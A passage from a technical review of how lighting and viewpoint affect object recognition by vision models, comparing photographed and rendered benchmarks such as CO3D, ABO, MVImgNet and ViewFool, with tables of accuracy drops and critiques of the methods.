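SNAP covers exposure well, but it holds the direction and colour of the light fixed. Renderers can change these separately. The simulated robot tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*, for example, vary the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights and whether objects cast shadows. For recognising solid objects, the photographic evidence is much thinner:

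| Effect | Photographs of solid objects | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | SNAP | other backgrounds and object types |
| Direction | iLab-20M, ALOI | the drop under a new direction, for current networks |
| Shadows | no separate test | whether adding or moving a shadow causes errors |
| Highlights | no separate test | whether shiny objects are harder to recognise |
| Colour | ALOI | the drop for current networks, especially under strong colours |

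The iLab-20M experiments didn't train under one lamp and test under another, and the drop on MiscGoods-Illuminations may involve a shortcut.

ALOI has had suitable photographs since 2005. It shows 1,000 objects under lamps at different angles and under light of different colours, with everything else unchanged. Researchers have mostly used them to test hand-designed measurements of shape and colour, as in *Evaluation of Feature Detector-Descriptor for Real Object Matching* (2018) and *Naturally Combined Shape-Color Moment Invariants under Affine Transformations* (2017). ALOI's light ranges only from reddish to white, so its photographs couldn't check *PUG*'s result for pure red and blue lamps. *ALCN* (2020) tests neural networks on real objects under changing light, including coloured light, but its photographs are in greyscale, so a change of colour can reach the network only as a change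 of brightness.

Most recent work on lighting doesn't test object recognition in photographs taken under controlled light. *Under One Sun* (2026) uses photographs of real objects to work out the lighting and materials, not to test recognition. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) studies recognition, but controls the lighting in a virtual environment. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) edits the shadows in real photographs and asks models about them. The models could often tell which way a visible shadow pointed, but did no better than chance at judging whether a shadow fitted the scene. A model that fails at this might still recognise the objects.

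The closest thing to the missing experiment is a small pilot by Yuan and colleagues. They photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars against black cloth, under weak reflected light, stronger light from the front and full-strength light from behind. With automatic exposure, the twelve model configurations averaged 62.5% accuracy, each tested on 12 combinations of object and light. Accuracy reached 97.9% when the researchers picked the best of 288 exposures for each combination, but with so many attempts some correct answers would come from luck. The lamp's strength also changed along with its position. To measure the effect of direction alone, someone would have to move a lamp of constant strength around many more objects and keep each object's exposure constant.

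## CO3D and Amazon's rendered products: one viewpoint test on both

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies the same viewpoint test to two large collections. CO3D consists of frames from phone videos of real objects, while Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) provides product images that the paper describes as rendered. The test searches for views at which a small camera movement sharply changes a model's output, then measures how much accuracy falls at those views. Using one method on both collections removes the differences in scoring that spoil many comparisons between renders and photographs. But the two collections contain different objects, and Amazon calls its product images photographs.

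### Phone videos and product spins

To build CO3D, Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (*Common Objects in 3D*, 2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose an object of a given category, place it on a solid surface and film it while walking all the way around it. The workers had to keep the whole object in view and avoid sudden movements that would blur the video. The researchers took 100 evenly spaced frames from each video and used software to work out the camera's position in each frame. They discarded the 18% of videos for which this failed, which left nearly 19,000 objects in 50 categories and about 1.5 million frames.

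The filtering probably makes CO3D easier than ordinary video. The software works out the camera's position by matching details across frames, mostly in the background, so it has trouble with blurred frames and bare rooms. The researchers also chose categories of stationary objects that are usually large enough to reconstruct in 3D.

About 8,200 of the product listings in ABO come with a "spin", a sequence of images showing the product all the way around. Michalkiewicz and colleagues describe 72 images per product at 5° intervals, in 103 categories such as sofas, lamps, pillows and wall art. They call these images renderings and mention random camera elevations and varying light, which would be unusual in product photography.

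However, Amazon describes the spins as "turntable photography" and should know how its own pictures were made, so they are more likely to be photographs, although nothing published seems to settle the question. The researchers probably used the spins rather than renders of ABO's 3D models, because they name the spins as their source and their 8,200 objects are closer to Amazon's count of 8,209 spins than to the 7,953 products with 3D models. If the spins are photographs, the test compares studio pictures with pictures taken in everyday surroundings and provides no evidence about rendering.

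### Finding unstable views

A model converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. Let f(v) be the features for view v, and let N(v) be the views taken from nearby positions and angles. The instability score is the average distance between the features of a view and those of its neighbours:

instability(v) = mean of d(f(v), f(u)) over all u in N(v)

The distance d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. A view with two neighbours at distances of 0.05 and 0.15 would have a score of 0.10. As a camera circles a painting, the score should stay low until the painting is nearly edge-on and the picture disappears from view.

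Michalkiewicz and colleagues called a view unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and collection. This makes 3% of the views unstable, or about two of the 72 in a spin, however steady the model is. The number of unstable views therefore can't be used to compare how robust the models are or how hard the collections are. The test is also closer to a search for bad views than to an average over all views. If accuracy on the unstable 3% were 24 points lower than on the rest, including those views would lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

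The researchers then used k-means, a method that groups nearby points, to divide each model's unstable views into two groups. They labelled the tighter group accidental, because different objects all look like similar thin shapes when seen edge-on. They called the other group out-of-distribution, meaning unfamiliar. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 described a dresser as a book in one accidental view. In an unfamiliar view, it mistook a mattress for a computer, perhaps because closed laptops are more common than mattresses in pictures taken from that angle.

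The method doesn't check how often a view appears in the training images. In the version published in 2025, Michalkiewicz and colleagues changed the label from "out-of-distribution" to the more accurate "other". In its supplement, they describe this group as including objects seen from behind or upside down and images with sudden changes of light. A rare view can also count as stable. If a model produces nearly the same wrong features for every view of a chair's back, none of those views will have a high instability score.

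The two groups also overlap in content. One person sorted 2,000 ABO views into equal numbers of accidental and non-accidental ones, and the models' labels agreed with that person's 78.3% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for CLIP to 88.2% for DINO, a model trained on unlabelled pictures. When the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, average agreement rose to 89.8%. The unfamiliar group must therefore contain many views that a person would call accidental, and part of its drop in accuracy may come from views that hide the object's shape. The researchers report no such check for CO3D.

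Different models found different views unstable. To compare two models' lists, the researchers divided the number of views on both lists by the number on at least one. The result averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unfamiliar ones. If the lists are equally long, two models share about 68% of their accidental views but only 21% of their unfamiliar ones. This makes sense, because geometry determines when a painting is edge-on, while a model's training determines which other views give it trouble. (The researchers also report 0.99 for stable views, but two models that each picked 3% of views at random would score 0.94.)

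### CLIP's zero-shot accuracy

Michalkiewicz and colleagues first tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. They report how often the right label was CLIP's first choice, and how often it was among the first five or ten:

| Collection and measure | Stable views | Unfamiliar views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, first choice | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| ABO, first five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
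| ABO, first ten | 80.0% | 56.1% | 4.9% |
| CO3D, first choice | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| CO3D, first five | 93.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% |

The researchers prefer top-5 accuracy for ABO, whose categories overlap, and top-1 accuracy for CO3D. On those measures, unfamiliar views lowered accuracy by 26 points on ABO and 10 on CO3D. Much of the gap between those drops comes from using two different measures. With top-1 accuracy on both, CLIP still lost less on CO3D's phone videos (10.1 points, or 0.31 in probit units) than on ABO (17.8 points, or 0.51).

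The results for accidental views are harder to reconcile. On ABO, CLIP's first choice was right less than 1% of the time, about what random guessing among 103 categories would give. On CO3D it was right 48.4% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing among 50 categories. Either many of CO3D's accidental views don't hide the object's shape, or something else in the picture indicates the category.

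### Nine models with a linear probe

To test more models, the researchers trained a linear probe on each model's features, using 80% of the objects for training and the rest for testing. Besides CLIP and DINO, they included DINOv2 (DINO's successor), ConvNeXt, MAE, SigLIP, DeiT III, DreamSim and SAM. DeiT III is a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and DreamSim combines CLIP with two other models to judge how similar pictures look. SAM here is a transformer named after its training method, sharpness-aware minimization, not Meta's Segment Anything.

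| Model | ABO, stable | ABO, unfamiliar | ABO, accidental | CO3D, stable | CO3D, unfamiliar | CO3D, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.62% | 73.97% | 63.19% | 98.84% | 95.22% | 77.46% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.08% | 88.35% | 79.29% | 99.74% | 96.51% | 87.34% |
| DeiT III | 91.43% | 73.00% | 63.80% | 96.08% | 74.57% | 73.45% |
| DINO | 92.37% | 78.41% | 69.35% | 96.71% | 83.41% | 70.19% |
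| DINOv2 | 95.26% | 76.39% | 72.18% | 98.94% | 84.01% | 77.49% |
| DreamSim | 97.96% | 86.93% | 79.89% | 98.75% | 93.12% | 76.96% |
| MAE | 93.97% | 89.72% | 70.93% | 93.97% | 90.26% | 66.49% |
| SAM | 91.79% | 75.49% | 63.77% | 93.92% | 73.81% | 64.12% |
| SigLIP | 95.95% | 81.82% | 73.77% | 99.85% | 99.10% | 81.21% |

The paper doesn't list the drops, but subtracting each model's accuracy on unstable views from its accuracy on stable ones gives them, in percentage points:

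| Model | Unfamiliar, ABO | Unfamiliar, CO3D | Accidental, ABO | Accidental, CO3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.7 | 3.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 10.7 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| DeiT III | 18.4 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| DINO | 14.0 | 13.3 | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| DINOv2 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| DreamSim | 11.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| MAE | 4.3 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 27.5 |
| SAM | 16.3 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
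| SigLIP | 14.1 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| Average | 13.7 | 9.6 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

On both collections, all nine models lost more accuracy on accidental views than on unfamiliar ones. The average drop for accidental views was nearly the same on both, but the average drop for unfamiliar views was about four points smaller on CO3D.

But these similarities in size depend on the scale. The models averaged 97.4% on CO3D's stable views and 94.2% on ABO's, so many of the CO3D scores are close to the ceiling. Converting each accuracy to probit units before subtracting gives a different picture:

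| Average drop | ABO | CO3D |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar views, points | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| Unfamiliar views, probit units | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Accidental views, points | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Accidental views, probit units | 1.09 | 1.45 |

In percentage points, the two collections give similar results for accidental views and different results for unfamiliar ones, but the reverse is true in probit units. Neither scale is clearly right, because probit values for accuracies near 100% depend on very few images. SigLIP got only 0.15% of the stable CO3D views wrong, and a handful of incorrect labels could account for much of that.

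MAE's accuracy on stable views is printed as 93.97% for both collections, which looks like a copying error. The other eight models all scored higher on CO3D than on ABO, by 3.7 points on average. The supplement to the 2025 version doesn't include a corrected table. The error would make little difference to the averages. Without MAE, accuracy drops by an average of 14.9 points on ABO and 10.4 on CO3D for unfamiliar views, and by 23.5 and 21.8 points for accidental views.

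### Differences between the models

The average for unfamiliar views combines very different results across models. SigLIP's drop shrinks from 14.1 points on ABO to 0.8 on CO3D, while DeiT III's grows from 18.4 to 21.5. CLIP, ConvNeXt and DreamSim also lost much less on CO3D than on ABO, and SAM lost somewhat more.

SigLIP's improvement on CO3D is smaller than it looks. Its error rate was about 4.5 times as high on unfamiliar views as on stable ones on ABO, and six times as high on CO3D, where it made very few errors. In probit units, its drop shrinks from 0.84 on ABO to 0.60 on CO3D, while DeiT III's grows from 0.75 to 1.10. These changes are still in opposite directions, but the difference between them is smaller.

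On CO3D, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DreamSim, MAE and SigLIP lost between 0.8 and 5.6 points on unfamiliar views, while the other four models lost between 13.3 and 21.5. Size may be one reason, since the four models that lost the most all have fewer than 90 million parameters and all the others except CLIP have at least 266 million. Training on captioned web pictures may be another, since CLIP and SigLIP learned from such pictures and DreamSim includes CLIP. This would also fit the high ObjectNet scores of recent models trained on captions, but MAE used no captions and still lost only 3.7 points. Nine models are too few to separate these explanations, and neither explains why CLIP and SigLIP lost so much more on ABO.

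The models rank in a somewhat similar order on the two collections. The rank correlation between the drops on ABO and CO3D is 0.60 for unfamiliar views and 0.50 for accidental ones. With nine models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in twenty, so this is only weak evidence that a model's robustness on one collection predicts its robustness on the other.

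Even within one collection, the models' drops aren't strictly comparable, because each model was tested on the views that were unstable for that model. DeiT III's 21.5-point drop and SigLIP's 0.8-point drop were probably measured on mostly different unfamiliar frames. SigLIP's features also changed sharply at its unstable views while the probe kept giving the right label, so a model doesn't necessarily fail to recognise an object from an unstable view. To compare the models fairly, researchers could pool the views that were unstable for any of the nine and test every model on all of them.

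### Differences between the collections

The two collections contain different objects, which particularly affects accidental views. A painting, mirror or rug looks like a thin strip when seen edge-on, but a sofa seen from the side does not. Hugging Face's *ABO I2V*, a video-search test built from the spins, leaves out rugs and wall art because turning a flat object is "close to degenerate". Flat products probably supply many of ABO's accidental views, so comparing these with all the stable views is partly a comparison of flat products with bulkier ones.

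This could also explain why CLIP was right on 63.2% of ABO's accidental views with a linear probe but on only 0.8% without one. A probe trained on edge-on views of other products can learn that a thin vertical strip is usually wall art. It would then get the label right without recognising anything in the painting. Comparing stable and unstable views of the same objects would keep differences between categories from affecting the measured drop in accuracy.

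CO3D's unstable views also include frames with filming problems. In the accidental group, something briefly blocks the camera's view of the object in some frames, and some frames in the unfamiliar group are out of focus. A blocked view hides the object's shape, but it doesn't show how a model responds to an unusual angle. So even if accidental views lower scores by nearly the same number of points on both collections, the reasons may differ.

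Some of the upside-down objects in CO3D may have a similar origin. The instructions asked only for an object on a solid surface, so a worker could have placed it upside down, but a phone can also save a whole video upside down. That would invert the room too, which is a different test from turning over a chair in an upright room.

The surroundings probably make CO3D easier. When a bag blocks most of a toaster, a model may still recognise the toaster from the kitchen counter behind it, and a linear probe can learn which surroundings go with which category. This would help explain CLIP's 48.4% on CO3D's accidental views. Researchers could test this without taking new photographs, because CO3D includes an outline of the object in each frame. They could blank out everything outside the outline and measure the drops again, then blank out the object and see how often a model can still name it.

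CO3D's more varied surroundings also make unstable views harder to identify. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the features of a single image whether the view was stable. It was right 82% to 97% of the time on ABO, depending on the model, and 72% to 77% on CO3D. They attribute the clearer results on ABO to its images being synthetic, but studio photographs with uniform backgrounds would probably have the same effect.

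Both collections leave out most of the tipped poses that caused the largest drops in rendered tests, because the ABO spins turn products about a vertical axis and CO3D's workers walked around objects at rest. The results therefore cover a small share of the views around mostly upright objects. They show that some of these views cause large drops in real photographs, which could easily be missed in an average such as Abbas and Deny's 5.2-point drop on CO3D. But the results can't show how much of a rendered drop comes from rendering, even if the ABO images are renders.

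### Photographs and scans of the same objects

Researchers could remove the mismatch between objects by photographing each object, scanning it in 3D and rendering the scan from the same camera positions. Each object would then have a photograph and a render from both a familiar and an unfamiliar view. If the drop in accuracy from the familiar to the unfamiliar view was clearly larger on the renders, in both percentage points and probit units, rendering would be exaggerating the effect of the unfamiliar view.

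Leclerc and colleagues came closest to this in *3DB*. They compared a real room with a rendered one, using objects from YCB, a collection of household items with 3D models, and others they bought and scanned themselves. A vision model's result on an object could therefore be compared with its result on that object's digital copy. But their 85% agreement doesn't measure how large the drops were. Their scans also tended to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so in a render from another angle, the reflections stay fixed to the surface instead of moving as they would on the real object.

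Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of photographs and renders, each showing similar but not identical objects. They searched the web for photographs that matched each 3D model, for example by a car's make, model and year. They then used Photoshop to remove the object from each photograph and rendered the 3D model in the same pose on the remaining background. They intended the pairs only for visual comparison.

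Several newer collections have the photographs and scans for a proper test. The largest, *OmniObject3D* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), contains 6,000 scanned objects in 190 categories, and 85 of those categories are also in ImageNet. The researchers rendered each scan from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere and filmed all the way around the real object with a phone. They took 200 frames from each video, worked out the camera positions and separated the object from the background. Someone could therefore render each scan from the phone's positions and put the photographed and rendered objects on the same background.

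*OmniObject3D* tests ten networks on point clouds, which record an object's shape as a set of points in space. The networks had trained on digital designs from ModelNet and scored 91% to 94% on new designs, but only 39% to 50% on the scanned objects. Rendering can't explain these drops of 44 to 53 points, because the test uses no images. Real objects differ in shape from designers' models, and that difference can lower accuracy as much as the largest changes of pose. This is a strong reason to use the same objects when comparing renders with photographs.

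The Digital Twin Catalog has fewer photographed objects but more precise copies. According to Project Aria's *Digital Twin Catalog Dataset*, it contains 2,000 scanned models that record shape and material. It also has 200 sequences of real objects filmed with camera glasses and 100 taken with a DSLR. The dataset includes each object's position and the camera's path, so matching a render to a photograph should be fairly easy. *Digital Twin Catalog* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the sequences were recorded under different lighting conditions, so they might also support a test of lighting on solid objects. However, the catalog was designed to evaluate how well software reconstructs objects in 3D, not how well models recognise them.

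*Google Scanned Objects* (2022) describes BigBIRD, an older collection made for recognition, as having 125 3D models, each with 600 photographs from known camera positions. The models lack the objects' undersides, so a render of a tipped object could have a hole where its base should be.

ABO might serve the same purpose. If its spins are photographs, any product that also has a 3D model could be rendered from the angles in its spin. Artists made these models, so their shapes and materials may be less exact than a scan's, but the renders and photographs would show the same products and therefore the same categories. Comparing the renders with the spins might also show whether the spins are themselves renders of those models.

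Nobody seems to have published the paired recognition test on any of these collections. It would need renders from the recorded camera positions, but no new photographs.

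## MVImgNet and searches for the worst viewpoint

MVImgNet contains over ten times as many objects as CO3D, but its videos show them from fewer sides. Studies that use it measure how well classifiers perform on ordinary views. Other studies build a neural model of an object from pictures and search it for the views that cause the most errors. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Some experiments connect them by training networks on the error-causing views and then testing them on both renders and photographs.

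### Videos of objects left in place

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *MVImgNet*, asked about 1,000 people to film everyday objects for about 10 seconds each. Each object had to fill at least 15% of the frame, and about 200 reviewers checked the videos. The collection has 219,188 videos in 238 categories, with about 30 frames per object. Only 65 of the categories also appear in ImageNet.

The instructions were to film a half or full circle around the object where possible. Yu and colleagues list the coverage as 180°, compared with 360° for CO3D. One reason for the limited coverage is that people left the objects where they were. *Supplement for MVImgNet* (2023) gives the example of a sofa that nobody could film from behind because it was against a wall. This keeps the surroundings realistic, but the collection lacks views of the backs of many objects and presumably of almost all undersides.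 The researchers also dropped about 41,000 of 260,000 videos, filtering out those for which software couldn't work out the camera's position.

*MVImgNet2.0* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the collection, which now has about 520,000 objects in 515 categories, according to the project page of Yu and colleagues. Adding objects doesn't supply the missing undersides, since people filming objects at rest will rarely see them.

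### Whether predictions stay constant

Yu and colleagues tested whether training on several views makes a network's predictions steadier. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, alone or mixed with five images from each MVImgNet video, and tested it on other MVImgNet images:

| Images from each video | Variance of confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 53.1% |
| One frame and four altered copies | 0.105 | 71.5% |
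| Five frames far apart | 0.103 | 77.2% |
| Five neighbouring frames | 0.102 | 77.3% |

The altered copies were recoloured, rotated or missing parts. They reduced the variance almost as much as real views did, so most of that reduction came simply from training on MVImgNet pictures. But with the same number of images, real views raised accuracy by nearly six points over altered copies. Neighbouring frames worked as well as distant ones, and small gaps between frames were also enough in the Toybox experiments.

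The first row is a doubtful baseline, because a network trained only on ImageNet has no label for most MVImgNet categories, and the paper doesn't explain how those categories were scored. The variance of 0.207 is also hard to interpret. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. If 0.207 were the variance across views of a typical object, the network's confidence would have to keep jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The figure may be a standard deviation, or it may pool different objects, in which case it also includes differences between objects.

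In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues started with MoCo-v2, a network that had learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures, and trained it to give similar outputs for two frames of the same video. Accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 71.2%. The same kind of training had added 27 points on Toybox, but in a network that started from scratch.

Yu and colleagues also compared MVImgNet with CO3D as training data. A network trained on ImageNet and CO3D scored 57.9% on MVImgNet, while one trained on ImageNet and MVImgNet scored 84.8% on CO3D. They take this as evidence that MVImgNet makes networks more robust to viewpoint. A simpler explanation is that MVImgNet has almost five times as many categories as CO3D, so the network trained on CO3D was tested on many categories that were not in its training data.

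### Segmenting objects from new angles

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, measured how well models segment objects (mark the pixels that belong to each one) at different viewing angles. They chose 15 MVImgNet categories, including stoves, toy cats and broccoli, and took seven frames per object at 15° steps from 0° to 90°. The 0° frame is the first in the video, so it doesn't necessarily show the object's front.

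They tested seven encoders, networks that turn each small patch of an image into a list of features, and did no further training. Instead, they stored the patches from certain reference angles together with the correct labels. For each patch in a new view, they found the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels into a prediction. The score for a category is the intersection over union:

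IoU = pixels in both the predicted and the correct area / pixels in at least one of them

The table gives the mean over the 15 categories and the background:

| Encoder | Learned from | References at 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | References at 0°, 90° | Reference at 0° only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | unlabelled pictures | 0.809 | 0.790 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled pictures | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
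| CLIP | captioned pictures | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| DINO | unlabelled pictures | 0.782 | 0.748 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | other models | 0.653 | 0.592 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | captioned pictures | 0.564 | 0.530 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | captioned pictures | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.462 |

DINOv3 scored highest throughout. Lilova and colleagues suggest that the DINO models do well because their training rewards similar features for different versions of the same picture. But with one reference angle, CLIP, which was trained on captions, did better than the original DINO. CLIP also scored much closer to DINOv2 than to SigLIP2 or TIPS, so training on captions can't by itself explain the low scores of those last two models.

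To find where performance breaks down, the researchers divided each encoder's score at every angle by its score at 0°. They defined a breaking point as a fall of at least 0.1 in this ratio from one angle to the next. Only TIPS had one, at 30°, where its ratio fell by 0.115. C-RADIOv2 just missed the threshold with a fall of 0.097. All seven encoders had their largest fall between 15° and 30°.

The absence of a breaking point shows only that the score never fell suddenly. An encoder that lost 0.09 at each of the six steps would have no breaking point, but would still lose more than half its score by 90°.

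This ranking differs sharply from the classification results on CO3D, where SigLIP lost only 0.8 points on unfamiliar views and DINOv2 lost 14.9. SigLIP2 is newer than SigLIP, and the tasks also differ. Suppose a mug covers 100 patches, and an encoder labels 60 of them "mug" and the other 40 "background". Its IoU for the mug is 0.6, but a classifier needs just one label for the whole picture and could easily get it right.

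The training differs too. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned to match a summary of the whole picture with its caption, which does little to make each patch's features describe only that patch's part of the object. The scoring may also disadvantage some encoders, because looking up similar patches weights all features equally, whereas a linear probe can learn which ones matter. DINOv3's lead is therefore good evidence about its patch features at angles up to 90° from a reference view, but not about which model is best at naming a tipped chair.

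### Searching for a region of bad views

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) looked for the views on which a classifier does worst. Their method needs only pictures of an object from known camera positions. It uses them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a new view, software follows a line from the camera through each pixel and combines the colours along it.

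A viewpoint v consists of three camera angles and three shifts of the camera's position. Let R(v) be the rendered image, f the classifier and y the correct label. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. ViewFool searches for a probability distribution p over viewpoints that maximises:

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p), where H(p) = −E[log p(v)]

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. If it were the only term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst view. The second term, the entropy, is larger for more spread-out distributions, and λ sets its weight. With the entropy term, the search looks for a whole region of bad views.

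A region is more useful than a single view for checking the result with a real camera, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right position. A region also guards against flaws in the NeRF, since a smudge might fool the classifier in one rendered view but is unlikely to do so across a whole region. For ResNet-50, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of one camera angle from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the error rate over the region fell only from 92.0% to 88.8%.

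Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic objects. On the ordinary views used to train the NeRFs, ResNet-50 was right 80.7% of the time and ViT-B/16, a transformer, 79.3%. The error rates on other views were:

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random views within the permitted range | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Random views from the region found by search | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the region, rendered by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
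| Centre of the region, rendered from the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

The images in the last row, which the paper calls "real", are ordinary renders of synthetic objects. The row still shows that flaws in the NeRF didn't cause most of the failures. Without the entropy term, the last two figures were 87% and 77%, so searching for a region helped the failures carry over.

### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

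ImageNet-V is a test set made from these views, with 100 images of each object on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.9%, from a large MAE model. A typical classifier therefore lost at least 20 points, even though the search had targeted only ResNet-50. Searching against each classifier separately would probably find views that lower its score further.

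In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a larger version, ImageNet-V+, from 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 categories. Their search method, GMVFool, can find several separate regions of viewpoints for each object, such as one above it and another behind it. The best of the 40 classifiers with standard training, again a large MAE model, scored 29.4% on the resulting images.

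Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep objects recognisable, but they don't report testing this with people. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from accidental viewpoints, which people would also find difficult.

### Taking the searches back to real objects

Dong and colleagues also ran ViewFool on eight real objects. They photographed each one 100 times with a phone, trained a NeRF on the photographs and searched it for views that would fool ResNet-50. They then filmed the real object from around the centre of the region they had found. The table shows the share of 100 video frames that the network mislabelled:

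| Object | Mislabelled frames |
|---|---|
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Orange | 0% |

In the published examples, ResNet-50 classified the school bus as a harmonica and the pineapple as a plate. The search failed on the orange, unsurprisingly, since it looks much the same from every side. The objects stood on white paper, but the method also worked on a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in ordinary surroundings.

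This is the most direct photographic support for the searches on rendered images. It covers only 12 objects and one older network, ResNet-50, and the researchers don't report how often that network mislabelled ordinary frames of the same objects. Still, the failures occurred in real video, so they can't be artifacts of image synthesis.

High average accuracy on ordinary videos wouldn't refute these results. Suppose a network fails in a region that covers 1% of the views around an object. Thirty frames chosen at random would all miss the region 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). MVImgNet's frames instead follow one path around the object. If the region lies above or below that path, more frames along the path would miss it too.

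Average and worst-case results can differ greatly on the same objects. In the GMVFool experiments, Swin-B mislabelled 19.9% of random views and 73.9% of the views ViewFool found.

A search can't prove that a network has no bad views, because it may have missed them. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) address this with ViewRS, which gives a certified radius, a range of viewpoint changes within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same.

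### Training on the bad views

The paper that introduced GMVFool also uses it for training, in a method called VIAT. The search finds regions of bad views, the network trains on renders from them along with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the search then updates the regions against the improved network. For comparison, the researchers trained another network on random views of the same objects. The results for ResNet-50 were:

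| Test | Images | Standard training | Random views added | VIAT | Gain from VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, views found by GMVFool | renders | 9.0% | 33.5% | 59.6% | 50.6 |
| ImageNet-V | renders | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% | 10.8 |
| MIRO | photographs | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% | 8.5 |
| ObjectNet | photographs | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% | 1.5 |
| CO3D | photographs | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 1.4 |
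| OOWL | photographs | 51.4% | 51.2% | 52.1% | 0.7 |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs hardly changed. On Objectron, a collection of phone videos, VIAT raised accuracy by 0.5 to 5.5 points in the five categories tested.

The improvement almost disappears on the photographs in CO3D and OOWL. These mostly show ordinary sides of upright objects, where training on strange views can't help much, whereas the first row tests views chosen to cause errors. MIRO, a collection of 120 objects in 12 categories, is the only one of the three multi-view photograph sets whose cameras cover the whole sphere, and its gain of 8.5 points is close to the 10.8 on ImageNet-V. The range of views therefore seems to matter more here than whether the images are renders or photographs.

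### Omniview-Tuning on renders and photographs

In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan and colleagues applied a similar idea to models trained on captioned pictures. Their training set, MVCap, has 4.6 million captioned images. About half are renders of some 24,500 virtual objects, and the rest are mostly MVImgNet frames. For each object, the method calculates a central point among the features of all its views, finds the five views whose features are furthest from that point and trains the model to move those features closer to it. The training changes only a small share of the model's parameters, for example 6.6 million of 151 million in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

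The researchers tested the models as zero-shot classifiers on the two rendered sets and on two sets of photographs. One was MIRO and the other was OOD-CV (Pose), which contains photographs of objects in unusual poses. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the extra training:

| Model | ImageNet-V+, renders | ImageNet-V, renders | OOD-CV (Pose), photographs | MIRO, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
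| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.1% → 59.5% | 54.4% → 61.9% | 46.9% → 52.8% | 33.0% → 35.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 44.2% → 61.7% | 58.1% → 65.4% | 48.5% → 56.9% | 34.6% → 42.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.2% → 69.8% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 42.3% → 50.0% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.0% → 54.8% | 61.4% → 64.0% | 48.9% → 55.1% | 34.8% → 35.6% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.6% → 64.8% | 64.2% → 69.7% | 48.9% → 55.2% | 38.5% → 39.2% |
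| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.4% → 75.4% | 77.3% → 79.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.8% → 54.8% | 55.2% → 62.6% | 50.8% → 55.2% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| Average gain, points | 16.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 gained 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+ but only 5.9 and 2.4 on the photographs. The average gain on ImageNet-V, which is also rendered, was 5.5 points, close to the 4.9 on OOD-CV (Pose), so the improvement does not necessarily depend on rendering.

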